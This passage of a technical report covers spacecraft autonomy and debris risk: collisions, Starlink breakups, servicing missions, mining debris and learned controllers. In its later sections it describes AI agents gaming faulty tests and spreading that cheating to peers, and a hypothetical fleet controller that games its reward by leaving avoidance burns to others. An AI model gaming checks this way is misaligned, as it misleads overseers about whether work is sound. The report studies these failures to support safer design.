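The Space Review blames the US military more directly, arguing that it had the data to warn Iridium but screened only a limited list of satellites and had apparently stopped screening Iridium's. Shepperd's results weaken this argument, because screening with the military's data alone would have shown practically no risk. According to Khutorovsky and Agapov (2025), Russia also had good tracking data on the two satellites, with average height errors of about 30 m in the ten days before the collision. Russian analysts would still have needed Iridium's plans.

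Shepperd's reconstruction examines a single encounter that he knew had ended in a collision, so it cannot show how many harmless encounters would have triggered the same alarm. Iridium has since shared its planned maneuvers with the US military, which checks them against its catalog.

Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided at 11.6 km/s. By June 2012, trackers had cataloged 2,201 fragments, 598 from Iridium 33 and 1,603 from Cosmos 2251, and only 315 had fallen out of orbit. CelesTrak expected more than half of the Iridium fragments to stay in orbit for over a century. Six months after the collision, it listed 488 approaches within 5 km between the fragments and Iridium's other satellites in one week, nearly half as many as the fleet had previously had with all objects.

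### Starlink 35956 and 34343

On 17 December 2025, SpaceX lost contact with Starlink 35956 at an altitude of 418 km. According to SpaceX's statement in *A SpaceX Starlink satellite is tumbling and falling out of space* (2025), the satellite's propulsion tank vented, its orbit dropped by about 4 km and it released a small number of trackable objects. Lowering the orbit by 4 km would take a braking burn of about 2 m/s, some 200 times larger than the 1 cm/s avoidance burn in earlier examples. After a day, the satellite would have been nearly 600 km ahead of its previously forecast position.

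Space & Defense's *Starlink reports debris-producing satellite anomaly* describes the failure of Starlink satellite 35956 as the first Starlink failure to produce debris, after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. An image from another company's satellite showed that 35956 was largely intact. According to *Starlink's First Space Debris Event* (2026), it had sunk to 365 km by 2 January, and trackers had not cataloged any of the fragments by then. It burned up on 17 January, a month after the failure.

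Starlink 34343 failed on 29 March 2026 at about 560 km, ten months after launch. *Starlink-34343* (Kruczek, 2026) reports that the radar company LeoLabs detected "tens" of new objects around it. According to Scientific American, LeoLabs suspected an "internal energetic source" rather than a collision and expected the fragments to fall within weeks. Kruczek's estimate is weeks to months. The satellite itself will probably take much longer, possibly years, based on Nicolls's estimate of more than four years for a dead satellite near 550 km.

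LeoLabs thought the two failures looked similar, and analysts suspected batteries or propellant tanks. The breakups were only 102 days apart, but that does not prove a shared defect. If breakups happened at random, on average once every 20,000 satellite-years, a fleet of 9,800 satellites would have about a one in eight chance of another breakup within 102 days of the first.

SpaceX lists four lost satellites in its filing of 1 July 2026. It suspects hardware failure in every case.

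| Satellite | Date of failure | Outcome given in the filing | Stated remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34343 | 29 March 2026 | No contact and still in orbit | Removed sensitive components from future designs and released software updates |
| 11678 | 3 June 2026 | Reentered on 25 June | Removed sensitive components from future designs |
| 36253 | 6 June 2026 | No contact | Removed sensitive components from future designs |
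| 32445 | 14 June 2026 | At about 462 km, expected to fall within 0.81 years | Removed sensitive components from future designs |

A new design cannot protect satellites already in orbit, but SpaceX can change their software or retire them early. The company says it often retires satellites before they fail.

The list of losses omits Starlink 35956, which SpaceX says had started its descent on 11 December, six days before it broke up. SpaceX does not say in the filing whether it had already noticed a fault. The list also omits two older satellites, Starlink 1525 and Starlink 1276, although another part of the filing shows that SpaceX had lost contact with them and that they had not reentered. Including these two gives six dead satellites in about seven months, or roughly ten a year, still only half the rate that Lewis assumed for a fleet of 10,000.

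### What kind of failure each case was

DART and Hitomi failed because their autonomous software turned bad data or settings into harmful maneuvers. Human mistakes in design and testing led to both failures. Galaxy 15 had a software fault, and the lack of an automatic shutdown made it worse. The Starlink breakups appear to be hardware failures, though SpaceX has not published a detailed investigation of either. The Iridium collision was a failure of coordination, and it produced by far the most debris because the satellites hit each other at high speed in a high orbit.

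None of these cases shows misaligned behavior. DART's software was designed to approach MUBLCOM safely, and Hitomi's was designed to hold the telescope still. Accurate data and correct settings would have let both do so. They would not have helped with the imagined controller that inflates its covariance, because it saves fuel by making the data worse. DART and Hitomi followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could trace the accidents to particular settings. Their records therefore offer little evidence about learned control.

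These accidents are also an unrepresentative sample. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025) attributes 214 of 282 historical breakups to accidental explosions, but of the cases discussed here, only the two Starlink breakups resemble explosions. NASA had to investigate DART because the failed mission had cost the government more than a million dollars, whereas successful dockings gave no reason for an accident inquiry. These cases therefore cannot be used to calculate how often autonomy fails.

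## Flight experience with servicing vehicles and mining craft

The wider flight record includes successful approaches as well as the failures covered by accident investigations. It also covers rendezvous and proximity operations, in which a vehicle deliberately approaches, flies near or docks with a particular object in orbit. The CRASH Clock leaves out this kind of steering.

### Why approaching is harder than avoiding

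Docking requires more precise control than collision avoidance, which only requires a satellite to stay away from one point. A docking vehicle has to reach a point to within centimeters, at the right speed and facing the right way.

Orbits complicate the steering. A vehicle below its target travels faster and pulls ahead, gaining on each lap a distance of

3π × (difference in height).

Ten meters of height thus becomes 94 m along the track. If the vehicle simply thrusts toward a distant target ahead, it eventually falls behind, for the same reason that an avoidance burn delays a satellite.

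Ground tracking can bring a vehicle to within a few kilometers of a dead object. The vehicle then has to use its own sensors to measure where the target is, which is called relative navigation. A camera gives the direction accurately, but it gives the distance only if the software can recognize the target's shape, and glare or deep shadow can prevent that. A laser measures distance directly. DART hit its target after its software failed to switch that measurement on.

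Dead objects often tumble. To stay in front of a docking point on a rotating target, a vehicle has to accelerate constantly toward the target's center at ω²r, where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and r is the distance from the center. A one-tonne vehicle 10 m from the center needs about 3 newtons of thrust if the target rotates at 1 degree a second, and about 76 newtons at 5 degrees a second.

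Braking thrusters also blow exhaust at the target. If the exhaust pushes on a solar panel 5 m from the target's center with a force of one newton for ten seconds, it could set a satellite of a few tonnes turning at roughly half a degree a second. A gripper that bumps the target without closing pushes it away, and even a slight push soon makes other operators' forecasts of its path inaccurate.

At some point it becomes too late to stop. A vehicle closing at speed v comes to rest after a distance of

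vt + v²/2a,

where t is the reaction time and a the braking acceleration. Take a closing speed of 10 cm/s and a braking acceleration of 1 cm/s². Software that reacts in 5 seconds needs 1 m, while a controller on the ground who takes a minute needs 6.5 m. Over the last few meters, therefore, only the onboard computer can call off the approach, and in the last meter nothing can. Near a tumbling object even a successful stop may be dangerous, because a panel can swing into the stationary vehicle. The vehicle has to back out instead.

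### The usual safeguards

Operators divide an approach into stages separated by hold points, where the vehicle waits while software or controllers check its sensors, fuel and position. They also set a keep-out zone around the target, which the vehicle may enter only with permission and along a set corridor. The International Space Station has a keep-out sphere with a radius of 200 m inside a larger approach zone 4 km long. If the vehicle leaves the corridor, approaches too fast or loses a sensor, it automatically aborts and returns to a safe distance.

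A passively safe path protects the target even if the thrusters stop working. At each step, planners check where the vehicle would drift without further burns, usually for a day, and reject any path that leads to the target. One common solution is to fly a corkscrew path around the target's line of travel. Position errors grow fastest along that line, and on this path the vehicle can still pass to one side of the target even if its estimated distance ahead or behind is badly wrong.

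These protections cover different kinds of failure. Passive safety works when a vehicle shuts down, but it offers little protection when bad software or a hijacker can still fire the thrusters. The automatic abort can handle bad steering unless it uses the same faulty position estimate, as DART's did. An intruder with full control of the onboard computer could switch the abort off.

### Servicing flights from 2007 to 2026

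Spacecraft have docked automatically since 1967, when the Soviet Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188 did so without crews. Cargo ships now routinely dock automatically with the International Space Station, which makes this easier by holding steady and carrying markers for their sensors. Collisions can also happen under human control. In 1997 a cosmonaut steering a Progress cargo ship by television link crashed it into the Russian station Mir, puncturing one of the station's modules.

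Orbital Express, flown in 2007 by the US military research agency DARPA, was the first mission to combine automatic capture with refueling and replacement of parts. Its servicing vehicle, ASTRO, practiced on NEXTSat, a small satellite designed for the purpose. In the early tests ASTRO waited for approval between steps, and in later ones it ran whole sequences on its own. Soon after launch, an attitude-control fault kept ASTRO from facing its solar panels toward the Sun, and NEXTSat controlled the joined pair's orientation until engineers could load a fix. In May a sensor computer failed when the two were about 10 m apart. ASTRO backed away as designed, which prevented a collision, but the pair drifted kilometers apart and controllers needed about a week to reunite them.

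Northrop Grumman's two Mission Extension Vehicles service satellites in GEO that were not designed for docking. Each vehicle pushes a probe into the nozzle of the client's main engine, grips it and then steers both spacecraft. MEV-1 docked with Intelsat 901 in February 2020, about 300 km above the GEO ring so that an accident would not endanger other satellites. During the approach it held at about 80 m and 20 m from the client. MEV-2 docked with Intelsat 10-02 in April 2021, inside the ring, while the satellite was still in service. In both cases software flew the approach between hold points and controllers approved each stage. In 2025 MEV-1 returned Intelsat 901 to an orbit above the ring and undocked, which left MEV-1 free to service another client.

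ADRAS-J, built by the Japanese company Astroscale, approached a harder target, the upper stage of a Japanese rocket that had been drifting in LEO since 2009. The stage was about 11 m long and three tonnes in mass, carried no markers and could not report its position. After its launch in February 2024, ADRAS-J inspected the stage from about 50 m. Its first attempt to fly around the stage ended in an automatic abort, and a second attempt a month later succeeded. In November it came within about 15 m, and the software aborted again because it detected a problem with the relative orientation of the two objects. ADRAS-J was designed only to inspect the stage and never touched it. Its aborts are encouraging because they worked near a real piece of debris.

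Telescope operators in other countries watched China's Shijian-21 (SJ-21) tow a failed Beidou navigation satellite out of the GEO ring in January 2022. In mid-2025 Shijian-25 (SJ-25), launched that January to demonstrate refueling, joined SJ-21, and observers saw the two apart again late in the year. Both operations relied on skills that also have military uses. China has published little about either one, so outsiders cannot tell how much fuel was transferred, if any, or how autonomously the spacecraft operated.

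The latest American servicing attempt ended before the vehicle approached its target. In September 2025 NASA hired Katalyst Space for $30 million to lift the Swift space telescope, which was sinking toward the atmosphere faster than expected. Kovac reported in *NASA's rescue mission for the falling Swift space telescope has failed* that Katalyst had nine months to design, build and launch its vehicle, LINK. LINK launched on 3 July 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* that a power switch for a reaction wheel failed about a week after launch, and engineers changed the software to work around the cause. Then a thruster valve stopped responding, LINK began to spin, and another power switch failed. The loss of the reaction wheels made capture impossible.

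On 19 August NASA and Katalyst gave up on capturing Swift. They still hoped to practice an approach, according to Williams (2026) in *NASA Announces Next Steps for Swift Rescue Mission*, but LINK never managed one. On 23 September, 12 weeks after launch, Katalyst expected LINK to reenter the atmosphere within about a day. Smith reports that its robot arms had deployed and its electric thrusters had worked. The flight therefore provides evidence about hastily built hardware, but almost none about whether the approach software was sound. Swift was fortunate that the valve failed before capture, because a later failure might have set both spacecraft spinning.

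Northrop Grumman launched a more ambitious vehicle, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, on 21 July 2026. NASA supported its robotic equipment (NASA, 2026). The vehicle is meant to attach small propulsion units to satellites near GEO, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission* (2026). Military Embedded Systems' *Robotic satellite-servicing vehicle and life-extension spacecraft launched by Northrop Grumman* reports that three of these units flew with it and that the company also spoke of future operations using artificial intelligence. The successful launch is not yet evidence that the vehicle's arms can safely handle a client satellite.

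### Whether servicing removes more risk than it adds

Debris removal could do the most good around 850 km, where old rocket stages account for much of the long-term danger. Suppose a dead stage there has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophic collision, or about 1% over a century. A flight to remove the stage then lowers the expected debris only if the flight has less than a 1% chance of breaking the stage up.

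That chance may well be smaller. A vehicle that touches its target at a few centimeters a second cannot shatter it, although it could rupture a tank that still holds fuel under pressure. But flight experience is too limited to show whether the chance is smaller. Operators would need about 300 flights without a breakup to show with 95% confidence that the breakup rate is below 1%, and they have approached only a handful of uncontrolled objects.

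A removal vehicle can also fail without touching anything. LINK flew low enough for drag to bring it down within months. The same failures at 850 km would have left another dead object in orbit for about a century, next to the stage it had come to remove. A vehicle of a few hundred kilograms would be a smaller hazard than a stage of several tonnes, so one failure would not cancel the benefit of many successes. An operator could reduce the danger by testing each new vehicle at a low altitude first.

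Simulations also include far more removal than anyone has achieved. *System Level Analysis and Management of Orbital Debris Using Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (2026) simulates removing 100 to 3,000 randomly chosen pieces a year, whereas SJ-21 moved one satellite in GEO and ADRAS-J moved nothing. Large stages are better targets, but many belong to Russia and can't be removed without its consent. Removing them would also leave the small fragments already in orbit. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* therefore considers removal alongside faster disposal, better tracking, shielding and ways to clear centimeter-sized pieces.

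The case for servicing is stronger in GEO. A docked vehicle gives an aging satellite several more years of use and can then carry it out of the ring, even if the satellite's own thrusters have failed. But both spacecraft then depend on one control system, in an orbit that drag never clears.

### Mining craft

Nobody has mined an asteroid, so the closest precedents for mining craft are sample-return missions, which have brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material in total. When NASA's OSIRIS-REx touched the asteroid Bennu in October 2020, radio signals took more than 18 minutes each way, so the spacecraft had to steer itself by comparing its camera images with a stored map. It was programmed to back away if it was heading for dangerous ground. The surface was so loose that the spacecraft sank about half a meter before its thrusters pushed it off.

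AstroForge, a California company that hopes to mine platinum-group metals, launched its probe Odin on 26 February 2025 to fly past the small asteroid 2022 OB5. The company built the 120 kg probe in under ten months for $3.5 million, according to *Hope is all but lost for private asteroid probe in deep space*. *Private Odin asteroid probe is tumbling in space* (2025) reports that contact ended 20 hours after launch. AstroForge first suspected its ground stations, which had broken equipment and interference. According to The Space Review, the company's later best guesses were that the solar panels had not opened properly or that a tumble had turned the antennas away from the Earth. AstroForge's debrief, *Odin't*, describes the chance of regaining contact as minimal, partly because the company no longer knew accurately where Odin was.

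Investigators have too little telemetry to reconstruct what happened minute by minute. Odin was heading away from Earth, so its loss put few satellites at risk. Its failure resembles LINK's in that both teams built a new spacecraft in less than a year and lost control of it before its main task began. Two cases are too few to prove that haste caused the failures.

AstroForge plans two more missions for 2027. According to the company, DeepSpace-2 will travel millions of kilometers and fly alongside a near-Earth asteroid. The other, Autonomy-1, is meant to complete its mission without any commands from the ground, as Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*. AstroForge calls this a first, but the claim depends on the word "complete", because DART also flew without commands in 2005 and did not finish its mission. A spacecraft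 that accepts no commands is harder to hijack by radio, but nobody can correct its mistakes. A better design for early flights would let the software work alone but keep a command link for emergencies.

### Mining waste and captured asteroids

An asteroid's gravity is so weak that mining waste escapes easily. At Ryugu, which is about 900 m across, anything moving faster than 0.37 m/s escapes. In *Meteoroid Stream Formation Due to the Extraction of Space Resources from Asteroids*, Fladeland, Boley and Byers (2019) simulated where such waste would go from four asteroids suited to mining. They released particles from each asteroid during the first ten years of a 100-year simulation, typically at 1 m/s. The particles came in six sizes, from about 2 micrometers to 0.76 mm in radius, and the calculation included the pressure of sunlight.

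Sunlight quickly spread the finest dust around each orbit. The largest grains from Ryugu stayed near the asteroid for 50 years, until a close pass by the Earth scattered them. When Fladeland and colleagues assigned 1% of the asteroid's mass to each size, the streams from Ryugu and 2005 YU55 exceeded the natural meteoroid background at the largest sizes. (The paper's conclusion has "smallest", which contradicts its plot.) The larger grains from the other two asteroids did not cross the Earth's path.

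Producing that much waste would take enormous mines. At Ryugu, machines would have to discard 7.4 million kilograms a day for ten years, roughly equivalent to digging up a soccer field to a depth of one meter each time. Fladeland and colleagues found this partly reassuring, but warned that digging might trigger larger natural losses. They assumed that companies would discard waste to avoid handling useless mass. Software rewarded only for the ore it delivers would have the same incentive.

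Such streams are unlikely to start a debris cascade. The largest grain in the simulation weighs about 5 milligrams. At 15 km/s it carries about 500 joules, enough to shatter an object of about 13 grams by the usual threshold of 40 joules per gram. It could still cut a cable or pierce a tank, leaving a dead satellite in orbit. *Furthering Asteroid Resource Utilization in the Next Decade through Technology Leadership* (2021) proposes an environmental impact study of mining debris before mining reaches an industrial scale.

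Moving an asteroid closer to Earth would also bring its debris closer. In *Quantifying hazards*, Roa and Handmer (2015) studied NASA's former plan to park a 500-tonne asteroid in a high orbit around the Moon. They found that up to about 5% of escaping fragments would cross the altitude of GEO, on average 63 times in ten years, and that none would reach LEO. In some smaller lunar orbits, no fragments reached GEO either.

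They also claimed that a complete breakup would raise the dust risk to satellites by more than 30%, but their own numbers imply a much smaller increase. They used a flow of 34 kg a second from the breakup, against a natural flow of 100 kg a second. If the fragments total 25 tonnes and each crosses 63 times in ten years, the average flow is about 0.005 kg a second. Individual large fragments could still be dangerous, and an average dust flow does not measure that risk.

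Distance offers some protection. *Space Debris Hazards from Explosions in the collinear Sun-Earth Lagrange points* simulates breakups about 1.5 million km from Earth. Only 17 of the 820 simulated fragments reached LEO, and none hit the GEO ring.

A large impact on the Moon would be much worse. In June 2025 the 60-meter asteroid 2024 YR4 seemed to have a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* that such an impact could throw up to 100 million kg of rock off the Moon. If the asteroid hit an unlucky site, about a tenth of that rock would reach the Earth, starting within three to five days. Satellites could receive up to ten years' worth of ordinary meteoroid hits within days, though for centimeter-sized pieces the estimate ranges from a few hours' worth to ten years' worth.

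No mining plan described here involves anything close to that energy, as the table shows. The first three rows assume a two-tonne servicing vehicle.

| Event | Relative speed | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle touches its client while docking | 5 cm/s | 2.5 |
| The vehicle, out of control, hits a satellite in GEO | 0.8 km/s | 640 million |
| The vehicle, out of control, hits a satellite in LEO | 10 km/s | 100 billion |
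| A 5-milligram grain of mining waste hits a satellite | 15 km/s | 500 |
| A parked 500-tonne asteroid falls onto the Moon | 2.4 km/s | 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 YR4 hits the Moon | 13 km/s | 27,000 trillion |

The parked asteroid would strike at about the speed needed to escape the Moon, so the impact would throw very little rock clear of the Moon. A servicing vehicle has far less energy but works among satellites. Even the slow collision in GEO would deliver 320 joules per gram to a satellite of equal mass, eight times the threshold for destroying it. Mining craft would pose a comparable danger if companies began to keep ore, fuel or processing plants in Earth orbit, because a loss of control there would have the same effects as on any other large spacecraft.

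## Experiments with learned control and AI agents

DART, Hitomi and the Starlink satellites all ran on written rules, so evidence about learned control has to come from experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers on the subject and found few that went beyond simulated tests.

### How training shapes a controller

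The method in all 203 papers is reinforcement learning. Engineers decide what the controller can observe, what it can command and how many points, or reward, each outcome earns. Training in a simulator then adjusts the neural network to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.95 and one decision a second, a reward a minute away counts only 5% as much as an immediate one. That is fine for turning a satellite, but a controller with these settings would ignore a collision due tomorrow.

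Because the sum is an average, training can allow rare disasters. Lu and colleagues point out that some methods limit a quantity such as collision risk, but that the limit applies to its expected value and not to each flight. For example, an average collision probability (Pc) of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 conjunctions allows one conjunction at 1 in 10 if the other 999 carry practically no risk.

A network may also encounter conditions in orbit that never came up in training. Engineers try to prevent this by randomly varying the simulator's settings, but they can only vary what they think of. Testing cannot cover every case, because a network with 39 inputs, each taking just ten values, has 10³⁹ possible combinations. Engineers can often prove mathematically that a conventional controller will settle on its target.

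### Two flights in 2025

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested learned control aboard the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. It used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that uses fans to move around the cabin. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight maneuvers in about seven minutes, including an undocking, two rotations and two attempts to dock again.

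The first docking attempt failed, possibly because the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. When the position error passed a limit, the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded. The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one in simulation and on the ground, and in flight it performed worse than the standard one had in simulation. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet verify such a controller as rigorously as a conventional one.

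Researchers at the University of Würzburg used a neural network to control the attitude (pointing direction) of InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite at an altitude of about 520 km (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*). Once a second, the network received the satellite's orientation error, rotation and wheel speeds and commanded three reaction wheels. The network first controlled the satellite in orbit on 30 October 2025, and the team then trained it further to stay within tighter safety limits.

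In December the retrained network made 13 turns in two series and settled within 1 degree of the target on every axis each time. InnoCube's standard controller did so in only 5 of 13 turns. The comparison is biased toward the network, because the standard controller was never designed for high accuracy. With only 13 turns, the network's true failure rate could also still be as high as about 20%.

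The flight did show that the network could cope with faults the simulator had not included. The real wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start and occasionally ignored commands. In the first series the turns took 66 seconds on average, compared with 34 in simulation, but all of them ended on target. The satellite's own gyroscopes both guided the network and measured its accuracy, so the results would not have revealed a false gyroscope reading like the one that led to the loss of Hitomi.

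Djebko and colleagues also had to guard against reward hacking, in which a network collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Along with a penalty for fast rotation, they added one for abrupt changes in torque, so that the network would not raise its score by switching the wheels back and forth between extremes.

### What a safety filter can guarantee

InnoCube carried a separate program, the Safety Cage, that would switch the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second or broke certain other limits, but it never had to. The Safety Cage also capped the wheel speeds at 1,500 revolutions a minute. Starting from rest, wheels with this cap can turn InnoCube at only about 12 degrees a second around its two heavier axes, whatever the network commands. Around the third axis they can turn it at about 24 degrees a second, so there the satellite depended on the automatic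 shutdown.

A run-time safety filter corrects commands instead of shutting the controller off. Suppose a vehicle at distance d from its target is closing at speed v and can brake with acceleration a. It can still stop in time as long as

h = 2ad − v²

is not negative. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a fixed positive number. This lets h fall quickly while it is large but never below zero. If the network's command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it. The network can then be as unpredictable as it likes, because the guarantee depends only on the filter.

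The guarantee depends on the filter's assumptions. At a distance of 5 m and a braking acceleration of 1 cm/s², the filter allows a closing speed of up to 32 cm/s. If a fault halves the thrust, a vehicle at that speed needs 10 m to stop and hits the target. Engineers can design the filter for the weaker thrust, but then it allows only 22 cm/s. Breeden and Panagou (2021) accept the same trade-off in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*. They prove that their controller stays safe and still docks under any disturbance within stated bounds, but the spacecraft has to fly more cautiously than conditions usually require. The proof also assumes that the target does not maneuver.

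A filter fails if its position data is wrong. When DART hit its target, its software estimated the distance at 130 m. With the same braking acceleration of 1 cm/s², the rule above would have allowed 1.6 m/s at that distance, slightly more than DART's speed of 1.5 m/s. A filter therefore needs its own sensors, for the same reason DART's investigators wanted an independent collision-avoidance sensor.

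Filters can also stop a harmful burn more easily than they can make up for a missing one. Switching off the controller was safe on InnoCube because the satellite gets enough power even while tumbling. But doing nothing may endanger a satellite with a conjunction ahead. A filter for collision avoidance would have to order a burn itself if Pc is still too high at a deadline, and it would need a covariance that the learned controller could not alter.

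### Learned avoidance and pursuit

Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, trained a network to decide when a satellite should dodge. An early burn needs less fuel, but later tracking data may show that it was unnecessary. Training minimized the cost

η × fuel + (1 − η) × risk,

where risk is 1 if Pc ends above a threshold and −1 if it does not, and η sets the importance of fuel. The team modeled its simulator on ESA data from 11,155 conjunctions, of which only 3% were high-risk. It then compared the network with a conventional rule that waits until 24 hours before the encounter. Dividing total fuel by fuel per maneuver gives the approximate number of maneuvers in the last column.

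| Conjunctions | Decision by | Fuel per maneuver | Total fuel | Maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Network | 2.2 g | 0.7 kg | 320 |
| Simulated | 24-hour rule | 4.7 g | 1.1 kg | 230 |
| Real | Network | 3.1 g | 0.7 kg | 230 |
| Real | 24-hour rule | 4.7 g | 0.6 kg | 130 |

The network made smaller burns but more of them. In simulation this saved fuel, but on the real conjunctions the network used slightly more fuel than the simple rule. The extra maneuvers would also have made the satellite's path harder for other operators to predict, which the cost formula does not account for.

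The choice of η made little difference up to 0.5. Above that, the network moved less often when the risk was high and more often when it was low. With η at 1, so that only fuel counted, it never moved. Ferrara and colleagues note that this makes sense, since staying put uses the least fuel.

Other studies simplify collision risk much more. In *Optimizing Mission Planning for Multi-Debris Rendezvous Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated debris-removal craft randomly faces a collision risk on 33% of its trips and has to go around a cube 5 km wide. This can teach a network to plan detours, but not how a real warning changes as tracking improves.

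*Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) gives speed as a reason for learned avoidance, because a satellite that decides for itself does not have to wait for ground controllers. But Starlink satellites already make decisions on board using fixed rules. Speed is therefore an argument for onboard autonomy in general, and the case for learning would have to rest on another advantage, such as lower fuel use.

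Pursuit is a more natural use for learned control, because the best move depends on an opponent whose behavior is hard to write into rules. Lu and colleagues describe simulated duels in GEO and contests between swarms. One system handled different team sizes, but only when the ratio between the teams was similar to those in its training. Hardware tests can also demonstrate less than they appear to. In one formation-flying study, eight vehicles floating on air cushions followed precomputed paths, so the learned controller did not steer them during the test.

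### A hypothetical fleet that leaves the burns to others

In a hypothetical example of a misstated objective, with invented penalties, a company trains its fleet's avoidance software on records of conjunctions with other operators' satellites. The reward function penalizes fuel use and lost service time, and adds a huge penalty if the collision probability (Pc) is still high at closest approach. *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses a similar reward, with a penalty for the burn and a large penalty for unresolved risk.

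Let a burn 24 hours ahead cost 1 unit. A burn 6 hours ahead has to be four times as strong to shift the satellite as far, so let it cost 4. In the training records, the other satellite moves in time in 90% of cases. Waiting then costs nothing nine times out of ten and 4 units otherwise, for an average of

0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Waiting uses 60% less fuel than moving early, so the network learns to wait. It would do so whenever other operators move in more than 75% of cases. The company sees lower fuel bills and no conjunction in which the collision probability stayed high. The software is maximizing its reward as designed, but other operators now make most of the avoidance maneuvers.

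This becomes dangerous when another company trains its fleet in the same way. Both satellites then wait and burn six hours before the encounter. Each may receive the other's plan too late, and the two burns could cancel each other out. The training records contained few such cases, so the network had little chance to learn a better response.

The company could add a penalty of 1 unit each time the other satellite has to move. Waiting would then carry a penalty of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 units, more than the penalty for moving early. A fixed right-of-way rule would be safer still, because it would work even if the other fleet's habits changed. Outsiders could spot the problem by counting how often each side moves, but not from a list of failed maneuvers like the one SpaceX files.

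Ferrara's network could not have learned this trick, because only one of the two objects in its simulator could move, but a network trained alongside other fleets could learn it. Lu and colleagues note that when one spacecraft's maneuver changes another's risk, it is harder to work out which decisions led to the outcome, which also makes such a reward harder to design.

### Language models as pilots and planners

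Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have flown spacecraft in a video game with fairly realistic orbital mechanics. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes a model entered in a competition based on the game. The model received positions and speeds as text and replied with the direction in which to thrust. The team came second in both editions of the competition. The table shows how close different pilots came to a spacecraft that fled at full thrust when they approached.

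| Pilot | Average closest distance |
|---|---|
| Human player | 6 m |
| GPT-3.5, shown an example of step-by-step reasoning | 22 m |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained on 50 flights by a simple program | 30 m |
| The simple program itself | 36 m |
| Conventional predictive controller | 48 m |
| LLaMA-3-8B without this training | 141 m |
| Reinforcement-learning controller | 2,346 m |

Without the worked example, GPT-3.5 failed outright in 37.5% of runs, mostly because it wrote its commands in the wrong format. LLaMA took more than three seconds to answer even after training. During that delay, a spacecraft would travel only about 30 cm at a docking speed of 10 cm/s, but more than 30 m at 10 m/s. Another version of GPT-3.5 kept overshooting because, according to Carrasco and colleagues, it followed a hint in its instructions to accelerate toward the target and did not brake. These models are several generations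 old, so the distances are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

More recent work gives language models better tools. *SpaceMind* (2026) tested a language model that can also interpret images. The model used a camera and a laser range sensor to inspect and approach satellites in 192 runs, some in a detailed simulator and some with a robot in a laboratory.

Other projects keep the model on the ground, where its mistakes are easier to catch and it could help with slow planning work. According to Chapin and colleagues, an expert needs hours or days to prepare and check a single movement of the robotic arms built for DARPA's satellite-servicing program. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a language model turns an operator's request into a rendezvous plan, and conventional software works out the trajectory. The best models filled in incomplete mission specifications exactly as intended 98% of the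 time. A smaller model improved from 75% to 88% when a checking program let it revise its answers. The trajectory software can reject a physically impossible path, but it cannot detect when a safe path leads to the wrong satellite.

### Whether cheating could spread through a fleet

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, can learn bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Every agent had to solve a programming problem with one incorrect test among its tests, so no correct program could pass them all. The rules required agents to report such a problem and forbade code that merely produced the answer the test expected.

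Few agents cheated when working alone. Of those who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in every network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The smaller experiments, in which Vaid changed only what agents saw, give better evidence of cause and effect, because cheating neighbors were not assigned at random in the networks. Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

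There are good reasons to doubt that this applies to satellites. Most satellites follow fixed rules and cannot imitate anything. Even InnoCube's neural network received no input about other satellites' behavior and did not keep learning in orbit. The experimental results also varied. Most of the experiments used a single model, and a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

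However, a bad behavior can spread through a fleet without imitation, since every satellite may run the same software. Imitation could matter if operators retrained their controllers on maneuvers that an automatic check had accepted. In the hypothetical fleet, each decision to wait would pass a check based only on the final collision probability (Pc), then become a training example for the next version of the controller.

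The results apply most directly to AI agents that write and test spacecraft software on the ground, because Vaid's agents were doing similar work. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a language model that designs controllers and runs experiments on them but never commands a spacecraft. The system repeats promising tests with new random numbers and removes the model's changes one at a time to see which ones helped. These checks should catch lucky results, but they are less likely to catch a controller that exploits an error in the simulator, because every repeat contains the same error.

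## Evidence for the cause of a breakup and the intent of an approach

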